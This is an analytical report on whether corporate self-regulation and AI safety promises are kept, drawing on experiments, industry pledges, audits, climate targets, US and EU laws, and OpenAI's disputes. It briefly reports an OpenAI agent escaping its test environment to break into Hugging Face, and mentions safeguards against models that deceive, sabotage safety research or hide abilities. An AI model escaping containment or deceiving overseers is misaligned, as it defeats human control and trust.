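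xAI went the other way. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, presented the companies' participation in the survey as a win for transparency. xAI received a D in that edition and did not answer the next survey. The institute gives no reason, but a company that expects a bad grade may see little benefit in supplying evidence for it.

Wang and colleagues have published only one round of scores, so nobody can yet compare the same 16 companies before and after publication. A later round would help, but companies might have improved without the published scores. A better test would be to score every company privately, publish the scores of a random half at once and the rest a year later, and compare what the two groups changed during that year. With so few companies, the test could detect only a large effect.

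## Experiments and large samples from outside the AI industry

AI companies have faced few well-documented decisions that tested a promise, and the companies that made specific promises also differed from the others in size, customers and leadership. Researchers studying software developers, factories and corporate climate targets have had hundreds or thousands of cases. Two of the studies below used random assignment to determine who received a code of ethics or an independent auditor, so the groups should have differed in other ways only by chance.

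### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code intended as a basis for ethical decisions in computing. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects such decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and to make 11 decisions on matters such as collecting user data and reporting problems. They told a random half that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other half only that it rested on strong ethical standards.

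Seeing the ACM code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In one scenario, a developer could download the company's source code to a personal drive to work on it at home, or stay late at the office instead. Among the professionals, 5 of the 49 who had seen the ACM code chose the download, as did 6 of the 56 who had not.

The samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect. If about half the professionals in each group chose a given option, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 19 percentage points, so the study would usually have missed a 10-point improvement. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line appeal to ethics. A company with neither might have done worse.

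Earlier studies had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. They modeled their own study on one of those two, a 1998 experiment with business students. All of these studies used simulated decisions.

News stories may have had more influence than the code. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that cut emissions only during official tests. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write such software. The other students were significantly more willing. But the researchers did not assign knowledge of the scandal at random, and students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway.

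The result applies most directly to an AI company that circulates its principles and expects staff to behave differently. It is less relevant to principles that a review committee applies to a product, or that staff use to organise a protest. An explanation of the ACM code's latest revision in Communications of the ACM says that the principles should guide deliberation "rather than provide a rigid set of rules to follow unthinkingly". The experiment did not test a usage policy that bans a particular kind of customer, which would leave much less to the reader's judgment.

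### Joining an industry pledge

The US chemical industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply, partly because of the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

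The codes required activities but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no minimum, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

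In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the yearly emissions reports that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and sector.

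The firms that joined in 1990 tended to be dirtier than others in their sectors, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. In one estimate, the annual rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. Total emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a trade association could have cited a large improvement among its members that had little to do with membership.

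King and Lenox's explanation is that membership made companies look alike, so a poor performer could join, share in the programme's good name and face less pressure to improve. But members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990 than other firms did. In that case they were not really dirtier, and they may have improved more slowly because they had already made the easiest cuts.

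King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between firms. The effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This check relies on companies that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of these, since membership in the sample grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

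Comparing members with non-members also assumes that the programme did not affect the non-members. King and Lenox suggest that it may have, by drawing campaigners' and regulators' attention to them. If so, Responsible Care could have reduced pollution across the industry even though its members did no better than non-members.

Like Responsible Care, the White House and Seoul pledges on AI rely largely on companies' own reports and have no penalty for failure. They also can let weaker companies benefit from the reputation of stronger ones. However, AI companies file nothing like a yearly emissions inventory, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's comparison for signatories and non-signatories. A researcher could count published safety reports, but that would be like counting a chemical company's management practices instead of measuring its pollution.

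### Regulators, customers and certificates

Some companies follow through on promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when formal commitments to self-regulation were followed by better legal compliance at US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, or if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

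The finding about threats is compatible with King and Lenox's view that self-regulation needs sanctions, because a threat used to obtain a promise is different from a penalty for breaking one. A company that signs to make a regulator go away gets what it wants as soon as it signs, but the expectation of years of inspections gives a company a continuing reason to comply. Short and Toffel did not assign threats at random, so a less encouraging explanation is also possible: facilities that volunteered without being threatened may have been better run from the start.

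For AI, this suggests that a government would gain more from inspecting companies after they make a pledge than from pressing them harder to sign. It also suggests that pledges will have the least effect on the companies outsiders are most worried about.

The chemical industry eventually added outside checks. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to Lenox's criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. King later said, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also said that more successful programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups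 or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance impartially, and have a forum for changing the rules as they grow. The changes to Responsible Care address the weaknesses that King and Lenox identified, but a new verification rule does not by itself show that emissions fell.

Evidence from China suggests that companies with the same certificate can behave quite differently. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms certified to international management standards, which cover subjects such as quality control and environmental management. The firms chose how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from them.

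Customers can strengthen an AI company's promise in the same way if they want it kept and can see whether the company keeps it. The Pentagon, a powerful customer, did the opposite when it punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat compared two kinds of outside audit, whereas most arguments about such audits compare having one with not having one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

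Since 1996 the state had required such plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

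The researchers left 240 plants under the existing system and randomly put 233 under a new one for two years.

| Step | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Paying the auditor | The plant negotiated a fee | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checking the readings | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent, unannounced |
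| Rewarding accuracy | No reward | In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the existing system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. For nearly three-quarters of plants, auditors had reported readings just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

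Across all pollutants, auditors under the existing system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to roughly 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly where they were assigned and paid centrally. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better auditors volunteering for the new system.

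Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Plants therefore cut pollution mainly where an honest audit was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

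The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They argue that the parts depended on one another, because an auditor whom the plant could replace would still want a reputation for leniency even if someone else paid the fee. The Brennan Center's idea of a common fund for AI audits would have the same problem if companies could still choose their auditors.

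Much of the design could apply to AI. A regulator or industry body could choose the evaluator and ask a second team to repeat a random sample of the tests without warning. Anthropic's promised review of procedure partly matches this design, since the company commissions it but the Long-Term Benefit Trust can approve the choice of reviewer.

Other parts would be harder to copy. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and an evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a client's business is costly for an auditor. Two teams can sample the same chimney, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a model makes a catastrophe more likely, so repeat checks would work best for narrower claims, such as the rate at which a safeguard blocks dangerous requests. The Gujarat auditors also reported to an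 authority that could cut off a plant's electricity, while most outside reviewers of AI companies can only publish their findings.

### When a deadline passes

Climate targets are often more specific than AI principles because they give an amount and a year. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets for reducing emissions ended in 2020. They found that 88 companies (9 per cent) missed their targets and that the targets of another 320 (31 per cent) disappeared. At most 633 companies, or about 60 per cent, could therefore have reported success.

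The true failure rate could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if every company whose target disappeared had met it, to about 40 per cent, if none had. It is probably well above 9 per cent, because a company that expects to miss a target has a reason to stop mentioning it, but some targets may have disappeared because companies merged or changed how they measured emissions.

*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports, for example, that the 2020 climate target of Finnair, Finland's national airline, was missing from its financial statements when that year arrived. The company had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. A reader who looked only at the latest documents would have seen these ambitious targets and no sign of a missed one.

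The companies that failed openly suffered little measurable harm. Lu and her two co-authors found media coverage of only three of the 88, and no significant stock market reaction or change in media sentiment or environmental scores. Yet announcing a target had improved both sentiment and scores, according to a summary by the research library Altiorem.

Timing may explain part of this, since companies would have reported their 2020 results during the pandemic, when journalists and investors had other concerns. Some investors may also have expected the failures long before the deadline, in which case share prices would not have moved when the news came out. But those expectations don't easily explain why environmental scores, which are supposed to reflect a company's environmental record, didn't change either.

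More climate targets are reaching their deadlines. In *Emission Impossible*, Tonello (2026) reports that 84 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and warns that many targets are at risk.

The leading AI companies attract far more attention than most firms in the climate study. Outsiders quickly noticed xAI's missed framework deadline and Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smaller AI developers are closer to the study's typical company in the attention they get. Someone counting from news stories would have found three of the 88 climate targets that companies openly failed to meet, a much lower rate than the invented 60 per cent in the first section's example of journalists uncovering broken promises.

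### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a statement on the purpose of a corporation. In it, 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement was about as general as most AI principles and set no deadline or measure of success.

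Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, two legal scholars, asked companies that had signed the statement who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board had. Their paper *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) examined the governance documents of more than 130 public companies that had joined. Many had since updated their governance guidelines, but they had generally not added anything that improved the position of employees or other groups. When shareholders proposed that companies put the statement into effect, most companies replied that it required no changes.

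Some of those companies may have believed that they already served all these groups. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal examined the signatories' conduct in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* and found that they had broken environmental and labour rules more often than other companies in their industries. Like King and Lenox's finding that dirtier firms joined Responsible Care, this is stronger evidence about which companies sign than about the effects of signing.

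The method would suit AI companies. A researcher could check whether a company's principles also appear in its board's duties, its executives' bonus criteria and its contracts with customers. Google's consultants recommended including the company's principles in the Project Nimbus contract, but the final version did not include them.

### Wording, sanctions, audits and attention together

The settings differ in so many ways that a comparison between them is only suggestive.

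| Setting | Wording | Penalty for falling short | Outside check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Required activities, no targets | None in practice | None required | Members improved no faster than others |
| Gujarat, existing audits | Numerical limits | Legal, up to closure | An auditor the plant chose and paid | Widespread false reports |
| Gujarat, new audits | The same limits | The same | An assigned auditor, paid centrally and rechecked | More honest reports, and less pollution from the dirtiest plants |
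| Climate targets for 2020 | Usually an amount and a date | No visible reaction | None common to all the firms | 9 per cent failed and 31 per cent disappeared |
| Business Roundtable | General aims | None | None | Little change in governance documents |

Only the Gujarat experiment changed the outside check while keeping the wording and the penalties the same, so it is the best evidence here that independent audits can improve conduct. But the audits worked alongside existing penalties, and the plants that faced only mild penalties hardly responded. An AI company might behave more like those plants if its independent auditor doesn't report failures to anyone with power over the company.

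The evidence on wording is weaker. The climate targets were specific enough for researchers to identify failures years later, but nearly a third of them still disappeared. As the cost model predicts, precise wording matters little if nobody checks or if the company loses nothing when somebody does. None of these studies compared specific and vague versions of the same promise at similar companies, and none tested the effect of making a promise harder to amend.

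Public attention would be the easiest of these features to test. Researchers could list several hundred dated promises by companies in many industries, including AI, and randomly select half of them. As each selected promise came due, they would send its original wording to journalists and investors. If companies reported more results for the selected promises than for the rest, reminders would be a cheap way to get companies to report. To learn whether reminders also lead companies to keep their promises, the researchers would have to tell the companies in advance which deadlines they planned to publicise.

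## Company promises in statutes and courts

Corporate AI principles set no penalties for breaking them. Anyone who wants to enforce them has to bring a claim under a law written for another purpose, and courts have accepted such claims mostly when the promise was specific. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that turn safety frameworks into legal duties, although companies still write much of what they must follow.

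### Consumers, investors and customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Everalbum, a photo storage company, told users that its app would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they switched it on, but it was already on for most users. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made Everalbum delete the algorithms it had developed from users' photographs. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek large penalties from one that violates an earlier order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 on those grounds.

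Statements about a company's conduct can also count as advertising. In the 1990s Nike publicly defended the working conditions in the factories that made its shoes, and Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued it, claiming that the statements were false. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that such statements could be commercial speech, which has less legal protection than political speech. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, before any court had decided whether the statements were false.

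Most AI principles would be hard to challenge in this way. Everalbum's promise was either true or false for each account, but nobody could easily prove that Google failed to offer "appropriate opportunities for feedback". To challenge a pledge about weapons, the FTC would also have to show that the pledge mattered to people choosing a search engine.

State attorneys general, who enforce similar laws, have nevertheless begun to use them against AI companies. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company launched ChatGPT using deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a coalition of attorneys general wrote that the company might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency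 From OpenAI*). Neither accusation establishes that a published principle is binding.

Investors face a higher bar because they generally have to prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to the share price, and that they lost money as a result. In 2010 Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard after an investigation found that he had violated the company's code of conduct. The share price fell and a pension fund sued. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, holding that the code was an aspirational description of how staff should behave and did not promise that they always would. The court reasoned that otherwise almost any misconduct at a company with a code could become securities fraud.

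Similar reasoning helped Goldman Sachs when shareholders sued over its general statements about integrity and conflicts of interest. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that judges should consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the share price. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the shareholders could not sue as a group.

Companies take on more legal risk when they publish figures than when they make general promises. Massey Energy, a coal company, had published accident rates and called its safety record better than the industry average before an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. Investors sued, and after a federal judge let the case go ahead, they obtained a $265 million settlement.

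The whistleblower complaint about Google and Gemini falls between these cases. Google's promise not to deploy AI for weapons was much firmer than a code about integrity, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, unlike shareholders, does not have to prove that anyone lost money. But it would be hard to convince a court that helping an account that spent a couple of hundred dollars a month mattered to Google's investors.

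Customers can also sue for breach of contract if they can show that the promise was part of a contract. After the attacks of September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, despite the privacy policy on its website. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim because general statements of policy are not usually contracts, and the passengers had not claimed to have read this one. In a similar case against JetBlue the next year, the judge accepted that a privacy policy might form part of a contract, but the passengers lost because they could not show a financial loss.

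Courts are more likely to enforce a direct promise to one person than a general policy. A Yahoo employee told Cecilia Barnes that she would personally get fake profiles removed that Barnes's former boyfriend had posted. Yahoo left them up for about two months. In 2009 an appeals court allowed Barnes to pursue a claim based on that promise, though it said a general monitoring policy would not have been enough. The court added that Yahoo could easily avoid such liability by stating that it did not intend to be bound.

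### The legal cost of being specific

Company lawyers can learn from these cases that if outsiders can tell whether a company kept a promise, a judge can too. The legally safest wording is therefore often the least useful for checking the company's conduct.

A specific promise can still be worth making if a company is unlikely to break it. In an invented example, a specific promise earns a company $30 million through the trust of customers and recruits, but breaking it costs $80 million in fines and lawsuits. A vague promise neither earns nor costs anything. A company that sees a 10 per cent chance of breaking the specific promise expects legal costs of $8 million, so it should make the promise. If it sees a 50 per cent chance, it should stay vague, because the expected costs of $40 million exceed what the promise earns.

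Legal liability can make specific promises more informative, because companies that expect to break a promise have a reason not to make it. But lawyers may push even reliable companies towards vague wording, because a legal department takes the blame for a lawsuit and gets little credit when people trust the company.

### Laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. This duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights.

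The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law. By contrast, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them either way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

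| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must publish | A framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same, but the framework must describe its methods "in detail" | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks. The Commission's AI Office gets fuller versions |
| Must it follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs |
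| How it may amend the text | Freely, but it must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days | The same | It must keep the framework up to date with the state of the art, record the reasons for changes and give the AI Office the new version |
| Who enforces | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the law | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
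| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in 2025. The AI Act's timetable allows fines from August 2026 |

The American penalties are small for the companies concerned. A maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue for even the smallest company subject to the framework duty. Under the European rule, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Legislators in both states had considered larger fines. California's maximum was cut late from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, and New York reduced its limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's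 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

A court ruling could still hurt a company much more than the fine. In the first section's model, outsiders had to learn of a breach and then prove it. A judge's finding that a company broke its framework would prove the breach, and customers, investors and journalists could rely on it. The attorney general can also demand evidence that a watchdog group cannot get. But neither state gives the public a right to sue over a broken framework, so enforcement depends on whether each state's attorney general chooses to act.

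The rules on amendment are weaker still. A Californian company could rewrite its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new text on 2 March and publish the change as late as 31 March. Until then, outsiders would be comparing the launch with a framework the company had already replaced. Anthropic's voluntary policy does not allow such a gap. The European requirement to keep up with the state of the art gives the Commission grounds to object to a weaker framework, but the American laws contain nothing similar.

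SB 53 also lets companies decide how specific their frameworks are. A company has to describe its approach to outside testing, but it could write that it uses outside testers where it considers them appropriate, which would be hard to violate. Because a company can now be fined for breaking a more precise promise, the law may encourage the vague wording it was meant to replace with "objective reporting".

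New York's phrase "in detail" should help, and the state can add rules. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Vague wording is a problem for developers who must follow a law, as it is for outsiders checking a company's promises.

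There is a good argument for letting companies write the text first. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) similarly argues that companies have much of the relevant expertise and that governments can use their disclosures to write better laws later. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. If regulators accept vague frameworks in the first years, companies will have little reason to write better ones.

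### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first launch it had treated this way. The company had no definitive proof that the model was so capable, but it could not rule this out.

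*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The watchdog said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, in case it acted deceptively, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. OpenAI apparently released the model without them. The company replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

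OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear rule before the launch. It also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

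OpenAI handled uncertainty about the model's two abilities in opposite ways. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out. But it relied on indirect tests and staff judgement to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy, although it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

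"Reinterpreted" is the best label for now, since OpenAI kept the text and announced a reading that allowed the launch. A court that agreed with Calvin would call the launch a breach. The text's ambiguity might protect OpenAI less than it seems to, because SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public enforcement action under SB 53 by late 2026. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law lets companies choose their own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have amended its framework before releasing the model, which would have exposed it to criticism but probably not to a fine.

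### Hacking incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 either. According to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026), OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated, and its agent escaped through a software flaw. The law requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but most of its definitions of the term require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining definition covers models that deceive their developer, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in.

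In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but might also hinder competitors. A large company can afford compliance staff more easily than a small one, though the $500 million threshold spares the smallest developers most of the burden.

The law's protection for employees may eventually matter more than its fines, because staff are often the only people who know about a breach. If employees who work on critical safety risks report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, the developer may not punish them for it. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

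This could apply to the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. Their letter to the company's oversight groups might be protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had violated the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Conversations with METR probably would not be, because the law's list of protected recipients does not include outside auditors. OpenAI gives another reason for the firings, and there is no public ruling on the question.

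### Separate documents for legal duties

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. It said the voluntary policy reflects what it considers good practice, including where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. The separation also reduces legal risk, because if the whole policy were the company's official framework, every missed deadline or unmet ambition in it could become a violation.

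Keeping two documents may encourage Anthropic to set more ambitious public goals, since it can miss those goals without paying a fine. But it also lets the company keep its boldest commitments where the attorney general has the least power to enforce them. OpenAI similarly published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project's complaint. The complaint may not have prompted this, because European deadlines were also approaching.

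The separation between Anthropic's official framework and its voluntary policy may not be complete. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, which also describes much of the voluntary policy. An attorney general could argue that a company cannot exempt such a document by calling a different one its official framework. The ban on materially false statements also covers anything a developer says anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could probably miss a voluntary goal without breaking the law, but it could not falsely claim to have met it.

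### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. The government still needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to set aside a state law, because an order to agencies does not repeal one. SB 53 expressly gives way where federal law overrides it.

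Congress has considered several bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. The two approaches would affect company promises very differently. If Congress removed the state laws without a comparable replacement, American safety frameworks would become voluntary again.

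Illinois has also passed a law, and legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A company's framework may therefore offer little protection in military work of the kind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google negotiated in 2026.

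### OpenAI's founding commitments

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its incorporation papers committed it to benefiting the public and stated that it was not organised for anyone's private gain. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to help that project.

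Outsiders could hardly show that OpenAI had broken its charter's promise to stop competing, because OpenAI decides which rivals are value-aligned and left the details to case-by-case agreements. No court has treated the charter as a contract. OpenAI's incorporation papers have more legal weight because charities must use their assets for their stated purposes, and attorneys general can enforce that duty even if no donor or customer complains.

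OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and limited what investors could earn. In October 2025 it converted the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose along with profit, and dropped the limits. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* reports that Microsoft holds 27 per cent of the company, other investors and employees hold 47 per cent, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent. The Foundation still formally controls the company, but the article describes the result as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

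#### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, relying on a "founding agreement" that he pieced together from emails and the incorporation papers. He dropped that case in June and filed a federal one in August. By the trial in spring 2026, his main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, the allegation that OpenAI had misused assets given for a charitable purpose.

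The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) notes that they did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the jurors and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

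OpenAI won the case, but the verdict does not establish whether it kept its founding promises. Musk had three years to sue, and OpenAI had changed in stages since 2019. Gradual change is hard to challenge because an early lawsuit may look premature and a later one may miss the deadline.

#### The attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more influence than Musk. In September 2025, while reviewing the restructuring, they wrote to OpenAI's board about the deaths of young people who had used ChatGPT. They told the board that ensuring safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI’s charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, according to MLex (2025). They treated the mission as binding even though it was far vaguer than most promises that judges have dismissed as aspirational. They could do this because OpenAI was a charity and needed their consent to restructure.

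They used that position to obtain 20 concessions, by the count of the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The concessions appear in a memorandum with California and a statement from Delaware. The group considers the most important one to be that the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation would normally balance its purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit also kept a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release.

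These terms are more specific than the charter, and two state attorneys general can enforce them. But directors can still disagree about which decisions concern safety. A launch date affects both revenue and the time available for tests, so a director who wants to move faster could call the date a commercial matter. The attorneys general would probably need board minutes or a witness to prove otherwise. The pressure on directors will grow if OpenAI sells shares to the public as planned.
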